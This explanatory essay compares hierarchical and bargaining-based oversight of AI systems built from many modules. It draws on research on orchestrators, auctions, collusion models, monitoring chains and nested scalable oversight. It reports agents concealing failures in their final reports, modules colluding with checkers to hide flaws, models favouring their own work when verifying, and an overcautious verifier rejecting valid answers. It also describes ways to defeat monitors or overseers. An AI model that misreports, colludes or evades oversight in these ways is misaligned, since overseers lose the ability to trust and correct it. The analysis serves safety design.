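# Hierarchical and bargaining-based oversight of AI systems made of many modules

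## What is being overseen, and what would good oversight achieve?

An AI system made of many modules divides its work among them. Each *module* receives some of the information, pursues its own subgoal, and chooses actions or proposals. A module may be a large language model (a program trained on text to write text and operate software), a second copy of the same model with different instructions, or a small learned controller inside a robot. The *overseer* is the human or humans entitled to inspect, correct, and stop the system.

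Designers can choose between two broad arrangements. In *hierarchical oversight*, the overseer is at the top, and each level instructs and checks the level below. In *bargaining-based oversight*, the modules settle their conflicts by negotiation, voting or trade, and the overseer sets or enforces the terms.

Most of the literature calls modules "agents". Researchers disagree about whether they are agents in any strong sense, and "module" leaves the question open. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues single out systems whose components have partly independent states, objectives, capabilities or permissions, and whose overall behaviour depends on how the components coordinate. Inspecting modules one at a time is not enough to oversee such a system. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan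 and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance should apply to the whole system of interacting agents. After talking with firms in mid-2026, they also concluded that few organisations yet connect agents to one another on purpose. Coding tools are an exception, because their main agent already creates worker agents for parts of a task.

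### Two systems made of modules

An *orchestrator* is a module that assigns work to other modules and checks or combines their results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead module receives a user's question, writes and stores a plan, and creates worker modules, usually three to five at once. Each worker has its own context window (the text that a model can work from at one time). The workers search the web in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead module reads these and either assigns more work or stops. Once it stops, a separate module adds the citations. On Anthropic's internal test, this system beat a single copy of the lead model by 90.2%, though such systems process about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. All the modules work on the same question for the same user, so the result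 is not evidence about modules with conflicting goals.

*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a system whose goals conflict. A simulated robot feeds cats that wander over a 30-by-30 grid, and each cat leaves after a fixed number of steps. Feeding a cat earns a reward, and a cat's departure brings an equal penalty. The robot's software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring reward. Each cat gets its own sub-policy (a rule that maps situations to actions), which earns reward for that cat only, rather than sharing a single policy for the whole job.

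If one cat is to the left and another to the right, the robot cannot serve both at once. So at regular intervals every sub-policy submits a bid along with its preferred action, and the highest bidder steers the robot for the next few steps. Each sub-policy loses reward in proportion to its bid. Without that penalty, all the sub-policies overbid and the robot did worse. When the penalty applied to every bid, including losing ones, the robot completed on average about 73 more feeding requests than it missed. The best single policy, which learned from the combined reward, missed about 14 more than it completed.

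The idea of one learner per need is older. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated creature a separate learner for each bodily variable it had to keep in balance. They found that the separate learners needed less experience than a single combined network and coped better with disturbances outside their training conditions.

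### Why the subgoals pull apart

Separate rewards are the most obvious reason modules can have different goals, even when they run the same code. The cat feeder's sub-policies all run on one shared neural network and differ only in which cat each has to serve.

Modules that share a final aim can still conflict when each has only part of the information. *ODSA* (2026) describes a problem-solving system in which only the orchestrator remembers the whole investigation. Each worker starts fresh and sees only the problem and the one action the orchestrator assigned it. Two such workers may make incompatible recommendations, each sensible given the information that worker had. Anthropic's engineers saw a mild form of this problem when the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each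 other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Dividing work among modules can also create a conflict that nobody designed, in which a subgoal displaces the goal it serves. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier module that keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the task, because it gives too much weight to its own job of admitting only answers beyond doubt. The repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure.

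Hyland and colleagues point out that modules may belong to different owners, learn from different data and serve different objectives. Briefing the modules more fully does not remove this kind of divergence, because each owner wants its module to take its side. Contracts, platform terms and law also limit any one overseer's reach.

### Who holds the final decision

Under hierarchical oversight, the overseer holds the authority to decide, and may delegate it to an orchestrator and take it back. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the manual for a newer tool, sorts designs by what determines which step runs next: the model, turn by turn; a lead agent in charge of several peers; or a script that the model wrote beforehand, which can run dozens to hundreds of agents. The user can read the script before approving it, watch each agent at work, pause the run, and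 stop one agent or all of them. Approval is required by default, but users can switch it off, and under some settings the run begins without it. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes an interface that sends conflicts between subgoals up the same chain to the human. It marks each conflict, shows which sub-agents are involved, and offers alternatives to explore.

In the cat feeder, sub-policies bid for control of the robot, and a rule rather than a manager decides which one gets it. A human overseer can shape every outcome, without picking any directly, by setting how long a winner steers, the maximum bid and the charge for bidding. If the maximum bid is too low, bids cannot reflect how much a decision matters for each sub-policy, and control becomes nearly random. If the charge is too high, the sub-policies tend to stop bidding.

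A system in which agents bid for tasks can still be centrally controlled. In the 1980 contract net protocol, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager assigns it to the best bidder. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, rightly classes this as centralised control because the manager keeps the authority to delegate. Mixed designs are also common. Moore's examples include agents that vote for a temporary leader and then take its orders until the task is done.

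### A software release with three modules

The two arrangements are easier to compare using an invented example, in which a company uses three modules to prepare each software release. Builder writes new features, with the subgoal of getting them to users soon. Guard looks for security flaws, with the subgoal of keeping unsafe code away from users. Budget tracks money and staff time; it favours releases that bring in revenue and resists work that delays them or adds cost. A human release manager is the overseer.

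Four outcomes are possible. A *fast release* goes to all users at once after routine tests. A *staged release* goes to a small share of users first and spreads if nothing breaks. A *full audit* holds the version back until a complete security review is finished. A *halt* stops the release process.

| Outcome | Builder | Guard | Budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast release | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Staged release | 6 | 6 | 5 |
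| Full audit | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are *utilities*, which record how strongly a module's subgoal favours each outcome, whether or not the module has anything like a feeling about it. The size of the gaps between them matters as well as their order. Builder's utilities are 10 for a fast release, 6 for a staged release and 0 for a halt, which means that Builder would be indifferent between a certain staged release and a gamble with a 60% chance of a fast release and a 40% chance of a halt. Builder's 10 and Guard's 10 may not measure equal amounts of anything, but a procedure that adds the columns together has to assume that they do.

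An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no alternative makes at least one party better off without making another worse off. Halt fails this test, since every module gains from a move to any other row. The other three outcomes pass, because a move between any two of them makes at least one module worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore rules out only halt, and even that may be a mistake, because the table has no column for the overseer. If the release manager has learned of a serious flaw that none of the modules can detect, halt may be the right outcome, although all three modules rank it last.

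### Seven properties of good oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that such a person can influence the system in relevant ways, knows enough about its state and the effects of an intervention, acts autonomously and stays attentive, and intends to be effective. Self-control and intentions belong to the human, while causal power and epistemic access depend heavily on how designers build the system. Seven properties break these last two conditions down into things one can check.

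*Corrigibility* means that the system accepts correction and shutdown and does not act to prevent them. The release system is corrigible if it halts when the manager orders it to, even though halting leaves all three modules worse off, and if no module tries to prevent the order by hiding the flaw or rushing the release. The order also has to reach every module. According to Anthropic's manual, when a user interrupts a team of agents under a lead agent, the teammates keep running.

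*Error containment* is the system's capacity to keep one module's mistake from spreading or growing. It is measured by *error amplification*, the factor by which a multi-module arrangement multiplies the error rate of a single module. If one module errs on 5% of tasks and the whole arrangement on 10%, the factor is 2. A factor below 1 means the arrangement errs less often than a single module. Speed also matters because, as Reid and colleagues warn, a failure can cascade faster than a human can intervene.

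*Traceability* is the overseer's ability to find out which module caused an outcome and on whose authority it acted, as a manager would want to after a bad release. Reid and colleagues separate attribution, which assigns causal responsibility, from authorisation, which ensures that each agent acts on a mandate from someone entitled to give it. Both practices need records. When users of Anthropic's research system complained that it missed obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or broken tools until they added full tracing. The cat feeder is easier to trace because an observer can see at every moment which sub-policy is in control. Even perfect records may not identify a responsible module, however, because some outcomes, as Reid and colleagues observe, emerge from the interaction and have no single point of failure.

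*Truthful reporting* requires that what a module reports, upward or to its peers, match what it saw and did. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) define a breach as a final report that looks like a success on its own when the record of the agent's actions shows a failure. They tested 11 language models on 200 tasks with obstacles built in. On the tasks where they had disabled the file-reading tool, the share of runs that did not report the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. These models date from 2025 and each worked alone for a user, so the rates do not carry over to today's models or to modules that report to one another. The experiment shows that an agent can misreport even without rival goals. Bargaining adds a motive, because a module may gain by exaggerating how much an outcome matters to it. A procedure is *incentive-compatible*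 if each party does best by reporting truthfully, and the charge on bids in the cat feeder is an attempt to approach that.

Builder and Budget both rank a fast release first and may well press for it together. If they do, they form a *coalition*, a set of modules that coordinate their choices to get an outcome they prefer. An overseer may have no objection to this. *Collusion* is coordination between modules, or between a module and its checker, against the overseer's interest. For example, Guard might pass code it has not examined, and Builder might in return leave Guard's past misses out of the log. *Collusion resistance* means that such deals are hard to make and easy to detect. A checker can fail in much the same way without a deal. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) reports that Claude tends to prefer its own results when asked to verify them, which is a reason to doubt a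 Guard that is a second copy of Builder.

*Minority protection* means that the other modules cannot outvote a module that carries a safety goal. An auction offers some protection. Shabadi and Mallik concede that their robot may go to one urgent cat in a far corner and neglect a larger group elsewhere. This is a flaw if the aim is the highest total, but it would be useful if the lone cat stood for safety. However, a safety module can lose the auction even when it has the most to gain. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, where every bidder pays and at least three compete, the sub-policy with the most to gain from control wins with a probability of 1 minus half the ratio of the runner-up's gain to its own. With gains of 10 and 9, that is 55%. They suggest, as future work, ranking safety strictly above other kinds of objective. Too much protection is also a problem, as the verifier that rejects good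 answers shows. A Guard that could block every release for ever could not be outvoted, but it would be of no use to the company.

*Goal stability* means that the system's effective goal, which its behaviour actually serves, does not drift without a human decision. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses "goal drift" for behaviour that diverges from an agent's standing instructions, and reports that recent models held well to a profit goal in a simulated hedge fund even under pressure to abandon it. A less obvious risk in long tasks is that models lose instructions when they summarise their earlier work. According to Anthropic's post, each summary loses detail, and this can include a prohibition.

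Supervising a system while it runs can help, but a poor supervisor does harm. Shen and colleagues added a steering module to a five-role search system. Its interventions lowered the system's performance before training and raised it by 5.34 points afterward. All five roles worked on the same question, so the gain may not carry over to modules with rival goals. In a system of such modules, the effective goal can change even when no individual module does. If the company adds a second module with Builder's subgoal, or gives Budget's figures slightly more weight in each cycle, the system may switch from staged releases to fast ones without any human having chosen the change.

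## How does top-down control work, and where does it fail?

In a control hierarchy, a superior sets a goal, splits it into parts and delegates each part to a subordinate. Each subordinate reports back, and the superior checks the report and corrects whatever is wrong. A subordinate with modules of its own manages them in the same way.

### The cycle in a working system

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies this cycle to cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in the algorithms that protect data. Humans set the goal, and before work starts they specify the exact algorithm to attack and the computing power available. The modules then work around the clock with little further human input.

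The system divides its goal into stages of increasing difficulty. The algorithms it tries to break scramble data in repeated rounds, and a version with fewer rounds is easier to break, so the modules solve that version before attempting one with more rounds. A Coordinator module runs the project, and Engineer modules write and run the code. To report success, an Engineer has to hand over a *witness*, a concrete solution that a separate program of about five lines can test.

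The correction step targets two opposite errors. Sometimes a language model abandons an approach because the literature describes it as blocked, when earlier researchers had shown only that one version of it fails. The modules then start again, assuming the approach can work. At other times a model produces an argument with a subtle flaw, such as a miscount. To catch such flaws, blinded Referee modules try to refute each claim without using anything from the work that produced it.

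The system produced thirteen verified results for less than $1,000 in language-model costs, not counting the computing power needed to run the attacks. One result solved a public challenge that had been unsolved for fifteen years. Much of this success depends on the witness test, which determines whether a result is valid regardless of what the modules claim. Few tasks have such a test. No five-line program can confirm that a software release is safe, so the release manager must rely on Guard's judgement. The cryptanalysis modules also share a goal. Referees and Engineers play opposing roles, but neither gains anything if the attack fails, so the results are not evidence that the cycle would work between modules with rival subgoals, such as Builder and Guard.

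Researchers built hierarchies like this long before language models. In 1993 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed *feudal reinforcement learning*, in which a manager sets subgoals for workers and rewards them for reaching those subgoals, even if this doesn't help the manager's own superior. Moore describes a 2019 version by Ahilan and Dayan in which one manager learns to maximise the overall reward and several workers learn to achieve the subgoals it communicates. This team performed better than either fully centralised or fully distributed learning. A worker need not understand the whole task, which makes learning easier but also leaves the worker no grounds to object to a bad subgoal. Unlike Builder, which would favour speed under any manager, feudal workers have only the goals their manager gives them.

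### Loss at each handoff

Suppose the release manager tells the orchestrator to ship a new payments feature this month unless it could expose customer data. The orchestrator tells Builder to ship the payments feature this month. Builder starts a worker and tells it to finish the payments code by Friday. No module has disobeyed, but the orchestrator left out the condition about customer data, so neither Builder nor the worker received it.

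In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson used losses of this kind to explain why firms do not grow without limit. In his model, each level carries out only a fraction of what its superior intended, and the fractions multiply. If 90% of the intention survives each of four handoffs, about 66% (0.9⁴) reaches the bottom.

A flatter hierarchy loses less of the leader's intention because it needs fewer handoffs. If every superior directs 5 subordinates, reaching 625 modules takes four handoffs. If each directs 25, it takes two, and 81% of the intention survives. But each superior then has five times as many reports to read. Moore points out that too much information flowing upward can overwhelm a leader, while too little leaves it unaware of conditions below.

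Williamson was writing about human managers, and software has some advantages over them. An overseer can attach the original instruction, word for word, to every order at every level, so every module receives it, though modules may still misread it. A check at each handoff can also recover part of the loss. If it recovers half, 95% survives each handoff and about 81% survives all four.

The model's weakness is that it uses a single percentage. This suits losses that vary from one handoff to the next, as they might among people with different habits. But copies of one language model may all make the same omission, so that a hierarchy passes on every routine instruction and drops the same prohibition every time. An average of 66% would not show this. Modules with rival subgoals also have a reason to fill gaps in an order in their own favour. If the order says only to finish by Friday, Builder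 will probably resolve any doubt in favour of speed. An order to halt passes through the same handoffs, so it could fail in the same ways.

### Formal and real authority

Even when an order is transmitted perfectly, a subordinate may control the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows little about the options often does best to accept a well-informed subordinate's recommendation, if their interests overlap enough. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior could overrule it at any time.

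How often this happens depends on who has the information. Suppose the release manager formally approves every release but studies only one in ten closely enough to form an independent view, while the orchestrator understands nine in ten. If these chances are independent, the manager's own judgement decides 10% of releases. The orchestrator's recommendation decides the 81% (0.9 × 0.9) that it understands and the manager hasn't studied. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough.

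The orchestrator can also control a decision by leaving options out. If it offers the manager only a fast release or a staged one, it has already ruled out a full audit. Its report may be wrong as well as incomplete, as many were in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

An overseer of software can read a complete log of what each module did, which should give them an advantage that few employers have. But a tool that runs hundreds of agents produces far more logs than one person can read. If another module summarises the logs for the overseer, that module gains real authority.

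In Aghion and Tirole's model, close supervision also has a drawback, because subordinates who are often overruled have less reason to gather information. This effect does not transfer directly to a language model that starts fresh on each task, because it retains nothing from earlier rejections. Training could recreate the effect, however, if it rewards modules for proposals that the overseer approves. The modules may then learn to propose whatever the overseer already favours.

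*Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models organizations in which people get a private benefit from making decisions themselves. Subordinates' biased decisions are a reason to add layers of review, but superiors who lack information may keep decisions they should delegate, which is a reason to remove layers. A software module need not have this preference, but designers could accidentally give it a similar one, for example by rewarding an orchestrator for the work it finishes itself.

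### Collusion between checker and module

A check is useful only if the checker reports what it finds. Jean Tirole modelled this problem in 1986 with a hierarchy of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (Wu, 2010) describes the model, in which profit is the sum of the agent's effort and a productivity level that the principal cannot see. When productivity is high, the agent can reach a modest profit with little effort and claim that it worked hard despite low productivity. The supervisor sometimes gets evidence of the true productivity level, which it can hide but not fabricate, so the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to report that it saw nothing.

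The larger the bribe a module could offer a checker, the larger the reward the overseer must offer for reporting a fault. Let *D* be what hiding the fault is worth to the module, and let *k* be the fraction of any side payment that reaches the checker. The module would pay up to *D* for silence, so the checker could receive up to *kD*. To make reporting at least as attractive, the overseer must offer the checker a reward of at least *kD*.

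Suppose that in the release example a checker with no subgoal of its own finds a flaw in Builder's code. If the checker reports the flaw, the company will hold a full audit, which Builder values at 2. If it stays silent, the company will go ahead with a fast release, which Builder values at 10. Hiding the flaw is therefore worth *D* = 8 to Builder. Builder could offer the checker a favour as a side payment, such as leaving its past misses out of the log. If each unit that Builder gives up is worth half a unit to the checker, then *k* = 0.5, and the reward for reporting must be at least 0.5 × 8 = 4 to match the largest favour Builder would offer.

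The overseer can lower this reward by reducing either factor. Closing private channels between modules reduces *k*, and treating an admitted flaw less harshly reduces *D*. For example, if the company responded with a staged release, which Builder values at 6, *D* would fall to 4 and the reward to 2.

Another option is a checker that has a stake in the outcome. Guard values a full audit at 10 and a fast release at 1, so it gains 9 by reporting the flaw. Builder's favours could bring it only 4, so it needs no reward for reporting. But a module with Guard's utilities also gains from an audit when there is no flaw. Tirole assumes that the supervisor cannot invent evidence, which rules out false alarms, but a language model can easily describe a flaw that does not exist. The overseer would have to require evidence that a separate test can reproduce.

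Wu claims that an error undermines the whole of Tirole's paper, but the objection appears to fail. Wages in the model can depend only on profit and the supervisor's report. Wu argues that when the supervisor has seen nothing, the principal cannot tell high productivity from low, so separate wages for the two cases are meaningless. But the principal observes profit, and a contract can lead the agent to produce a different profit in each case. The condition Wu disputes serves this purpose by ensuring that a highly productive agent does not gain from imitating the profit of a less productive one. Wu's objection is not a correction by Tirole or the journal.

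Later models suggest that collusion is a smaller problem where evidence is solid and inspection is cheap. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler 2000), a supervisor monitors effort rather than productivity. If the supervisor's report is "hard" information, which nobody can forge, the possibility of collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel 2006) adds a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. The principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. *Corruption and Supervision Costs in Hierarchies* (Bac 1996) finds that a flat hierarchy makes monitoring cheaper, since one supervisor can watch several subordinates, but may increase the risk of collusion.

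Software can come close to these favourable conditions. A log that the modules cannot edit is hard information. If the overseer resets a module's memory after each task, Builder cannot credibly promise to return a favour later. The overseer can also test copies of a checker on code with known flaws and count how many flaws each copy reports.

Two of the assumptions fit AI systems badly, however. Tirole's supervisor keeps quiet because someone pays it, whereas two copies of one model may overlook the same fault because they share a blind spot, which a larger reward at the time of the check would not fix. A language model also collects no wages while in use, so a reward of *kD* can work only through training that makes the model more likely to report faults in future, and that training may work imperfectly.

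### A chain of credible monitors

*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) shows how trust can spread from one reliable point, even though every checker seems to need another checker. In the paper, a principal leads a team whose members work on related tasks. Each member learns things that help them judge similar work, as programmers do when they review one another's code. The principal can directly judge only work close to their own expertise.

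In the model, tasks lie along a line with the principal's expertise at one end. Each task has a hidden answer, A or B, and nearby tasks are likely to have the same answer. An agent can make an effort, at cost *c*, and learn the answer to their own task, or shirk and report an arbitrary guess. The principal cannot see effort, so the contract pays a bonus when an agent's answer matches a monitor's. For a monitor at distance *d*, the bonus must be at least 2*c* × e^(λ*d*), where λ measures how quickly tasks stop resembling one another. The required bonus grows exponentially with distance because a match becomes weaker evidence of effort.

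Matching answers are evidence of effort only if the monitor has worked too. The principal therefore starts with the nearest agent and compares that agent's answer with the principal's own. If the bonus is large enough, this agent does best to work whatever the others do, so its answer becomes a credible test for the next agent, who can then monitor the one after, and so on. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that such a chain is the cheapest way to make sure that everyone works, assuming that all the agents are rational and expect one another to be.

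With two agents at distances of 0.5 and 1 from the principal, and *c* and λ both equal to 1, the expected pay is about 6.37 if the principal monitors each agent directly. It falls to about 5.30 if the principal monitors the nearer agent, who in turn monitors the farther one, because neither link is longer than 0.5.

Mutual checking would be cheaper still, since the farther agent's answer is also evidence about the nearer agent's work. But then each agent's reason to work would depend on whether the other worked, and if each expected the other to shirk, both might. The chain prevents this by not using what lower agents know about higher ones. In a hierarchy of modules, that could be a serious loss, because the worker told to finish the payments code by Friday may be the first to notice that it exposes customer data.

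The chain also affects what work the team does. Because distant tasks are expensive to monitor, the principal assigns tasks that are closer together and closer to their own expertise than would be ideal. In an example with four agents, the distance between neighbours falls from 0.22 to about 0.16, which moves the farthest agent from 0.89 to 0.63 on the line, so the part of the project the principal understands least gets even less attention. If effort is costly enough, all the agents duplicate the principal's work. A safety team that followed this logic would test thoroughly for familiar flaws and neglect unfamiliar ones.

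Secret assignments can reduce this distortion. The principal usually spreads the agents out as widely as would be ideal, but occasionally gives some of them the same or closely related tasks and pays a large bonus if their answers match. No agent can rule out being in one of these cases, so all of them work. This would be easy to arrange with software, since a module sees only its context and running a second copy on the same task takes little extra compute.

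The assumption about shirking is harder to apply to language models. In the model, a shirker's answer is unrelated to the truth and matches the monitor's half the time, but a language model's careless first guess may be right much more often. If it matches 80% of the time, the minimum bonus for a task at distance 0.1, with λ equal to 1, rises from about 2.2 to about 6.6 times the cost of effort. If careless work matches as often as careful work, no bonus is large enough to induce effort. The model's agents also have no stake in which answer prevails, whereas Builder favours a fast release and may report that code is safe for that reason.

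### How many modules should one supervisor watch?

In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, December 2025), Ray asks how a designer should choose a team's size and rewards together. The agents are identical, and each decides how many costly resources to spend on the job. The designer sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output, and the noise grows faster than the team. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a share of the measured output. Because agents in the model dislike variable pay, noise makes strong rewards expensive.

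When measurement becomes noisier, a designer who can adjust both the reward rate and the team size should mainly shrink the team. Ray proves that if the variance of the noise grows as a power of team size, the best reward rate does not change with the noise level. For example, if the variance grows with the square of team size, the best rate is half the price of a unit of output. If that variance then doubles at every team size, the designer should cut the team by about 29% and leave the rate unchanged.

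Ray then adds a supervisor, also an AI agent, that can spend resources to make the measurement more accurate. The supervisor also earns a share of measured output, so it monitors the team to make its own income steadier. Ray concludes that the result about rewards still holds and that matching the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient. The second conclusion is a reason to be cautious about saving money by putting a cheap checker in charge of expensive workers.

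Under this model's formula, the supervisor monitors only because it dislikes risk, so a supervisor indifferent to risk would do no monitoring. Ray defends the assumption of risk aversion by arguing that very low payoffs could use up an agent's budget and make it power down. But a language model that checks work because it is instructed to has no income to protect, so the formula is a poor guide to how much it will check. The model also leaves out collusion and differences between workers' goals. Its advice about team size may be useful for modules that share one task, but it does not cover how an overseer should manage Builder, Guard and Budget.

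### Weaker overseers of stronger models

Matching the best supervisors with the best workers becomes impossible when an AI worker is more capable than any trusted supervisor. One proposal is for a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this *nested scalable oversight* and estimates how often it would succeed.

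"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" models each step of oversight as a game between an overseeing model and an overseen model that tries to defeat the oversight. Both models receive Elo ratings, as in chess. Equal ratings mean an even chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model also has a rating for general ability. Skill at a particular game rises with general ability only between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold a model cannot really play, and above the upper one further ability doesn't help.

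The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the capability gap at each one but creates more chances to fail. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a model of equal general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. If the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the two are evenly matched in a single step, and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four steps, the chain succeeds 52% of the time. Without the overseer's advantage, a one-step chain would succeed 9% of the time and a two-step chain 6%.

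Engels and colleagues had language models play four games and fitted curves to the results. They used these curves to calculate the success rate of nested oversight when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Judge which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
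| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger final models. Debate did best because greater capability improved the performance of judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the side being overseen much more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for oversight methods where the overseer starts with an advantage and benefits more from added ability.

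The percentages are estimates for models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody ran the full chains. Unlike most experiments with groups of modules, the games involve opposed goals, but one side just tries to defeat the other, whereas modules such as Builder and Guard agree on some outcomes and disagree on others. The Debate result also requires the two debaters to oppose each other sincerely rather than collude to mislead the judge.

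The product rule also assumes that success at each step is independent, which is doubtful when the overseers are closely related. If two overseers that each succeed 76% of the time always succeed and fail together, a two-step chain succeeds 76% of the time instead of 58%. Shared blind spots do more harm when the overseers check the same step. If only one of them needs to catch a problem, two independent overseers succeed 94% of the time, but two with identical blind spots succeed 76% of the time, the same as one alone.

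## How can modules with different goals settle on one decision?

Builder, Guard and Budget all prefer any kind of release to a halt, but they disagree about which kind. In a hierarchy, the release manager or an orchestrator would choose. Without a hierarchy, the company needs a procedure that turns three sets of utilities into one decision. Some common procedures lead to a fast release, others lead to a staged release, and an auction for control can lead to a full audit.

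### Adding, voting and drawing lots

The simplest procedure adds the modules' utilities with equal weight and picks the outcome with the highest total. A fast release wins with 18 points, against 17 for a staged release and 14 for a full audit. A majority vote gives the same result, because Builder and Budget both rank a fast release first. Under either procedure, Guard gets 1 point, barely more than it would get from a halt.

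A vote ignores how much each module stands to lose. If a fast release were a disaster for Guard, worth −100 rather than 1, Builder and Budget would still outvote it. Adding the modules' scores would account for the size of that loss, but the result depends on the scale each module uses. Suppose the programmer who wrote Guard had scored outcomes from 0 to 100, while the others used 0 to 10. Guard's subgoal would be the same, but a full audit would now win with 104 points, against 71 for a staged release and 27 for a fast one.

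Simpkins and Isbell (2019) produced this effect experimentally in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated rabbit had one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf, and an arbitrator summed the two modules' values for each move. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if someone else had written that module, the rabbit's score settled at a lower level. The result bears on cases like Builder and Guard because the two modules had different goals, although the rabbit's world was only a grid of 25 squares.

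Under *random ballot*, each module names its favourite outcome, and the system picks one module at random and carries out its choice. The probability of a fast release is two in three, and that of a full audit is one in three. No module can gain by naming anything except its favourite, because its answer matters only if that module is picked. Guard's average utility is 4, which is higher than under a vote.

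If the system draws one of the three modules at random to decide each release, a staged release that all three rank second can never win. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, call this flaw "no compromise". They treat moral theories as subagents of one system, each with a share of influence equal to the designer's confidence in it. They also describe a "doomsday button", an action that is abhorrent under nearly every theory but preferred under one with a tiny share. If that share is 0.1% and the system draws afresh for every decision, the chance that it has pressed the button after 1,000 draws is about 63%. In the release example, a module that had gone badly wrong would still decide a third of all releases.

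### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule. The parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose the company halts the release if its modules cannot agree, and a halt is worth 0 to every module. Each module's gain is then its utility. The rule selects a staged release, which has a product of 6 × 6 × 5 = 180, against 70 for a fast release and 40 for a full audit. Multiplication penalises any outcome that leaves one party with very little. If Guard valued a fast release at 3 rather than 1, a fast release would win with a product of 210.

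Nash derived the product from four axioms, which Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, use as a standard for automated negotiators. One is Pareto efficiency, and the others are:

- *Symmetry*: parties in interchangeable positions get equal gains.
- *Scale invariance*: measuring one party's utility on a different scale does not change the outcome.
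- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing an option that the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice.

Only the product rule satisfies all four conditions. Its scale invariance avoids the sum's problem, since scoring Guard from 0 to 100 multiplies every product by ten without changing their order. Nash's proof also assumes that the parties can agree on a lottery. If the modules can, the product is highest, at about 184, with an 83% chance of a staged release and a 17% chance of a fast one. Without lotteries, a staged release gives the highest product.

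Scale invariance alone would not protect Guard. Ecoffet and Lehman's *variance voting* rescales each subagent's utilities to the same spread and then adds them. This also makes the choice of units irrelevant, but in the release example a fast release still beats a staged one, 1.92 to 1.38.

One weakness of the symmetry axiom is that it counts parties separately even when they share a subgoal. If the company ran two copies of Builder, a staged release would still win, by 1,080 to 700. With three copies, a fast release would win by 7,000 to 6,480. A module that could copy itself could therefore change the result.

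Bargainers may reach the Nash solution unaided. Singh and colleagues note that later work showed that when rational parties take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. But language-model agents bargain in ordinary text and are not guaranteed to behave like the parties in that proof. Calculating the solution directly requires a full list of possible agreements, which is rarely available in real negotiations. Singh and colleagues trained a model to propose agreements without such a list. Its proposals never gave a party less than its disagreement payoff. On a measure of closeness to the Nash solution, they scored 99.45% on artificial problems, but 88.67% and 54.24% on two collections of human negotiations.

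### How the default steers the bargain

Suppose that when talks fail, the company now sends whatever code is ready to half the users without tests, instead of halting. This outcome is worth 5 to Builder, 0 to Guard and 3 to Budget. The change alters the modules' gains from the original outcomes but not their utilities for them.

| Outcome | Sum of utilities | Product of gains if the default is a halt | Product of gains if the default is worth 5, 0 and 3 |
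|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast release | 18 | 70 | 20 |
| Staged release | 17 | 180 | 12 |
| Full audit | 14 | 40 | dropped |

A full audit is ruled out because Builder and Budget would each get only 2 from it, less than they would get by refusing to agree. Builder now gains 5 from a fast release but only 1 from a staged one, so it would lose little by rejecting that compromise. The fast release wins with a score of 20, against 12 for the staged release.

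An overseer who sets the default can therefore influence the result without choosing it. But a module that can change the default has the same power. If Builder could schedule an automatic release for when talks time out, it would get the release without Guard's agreement.

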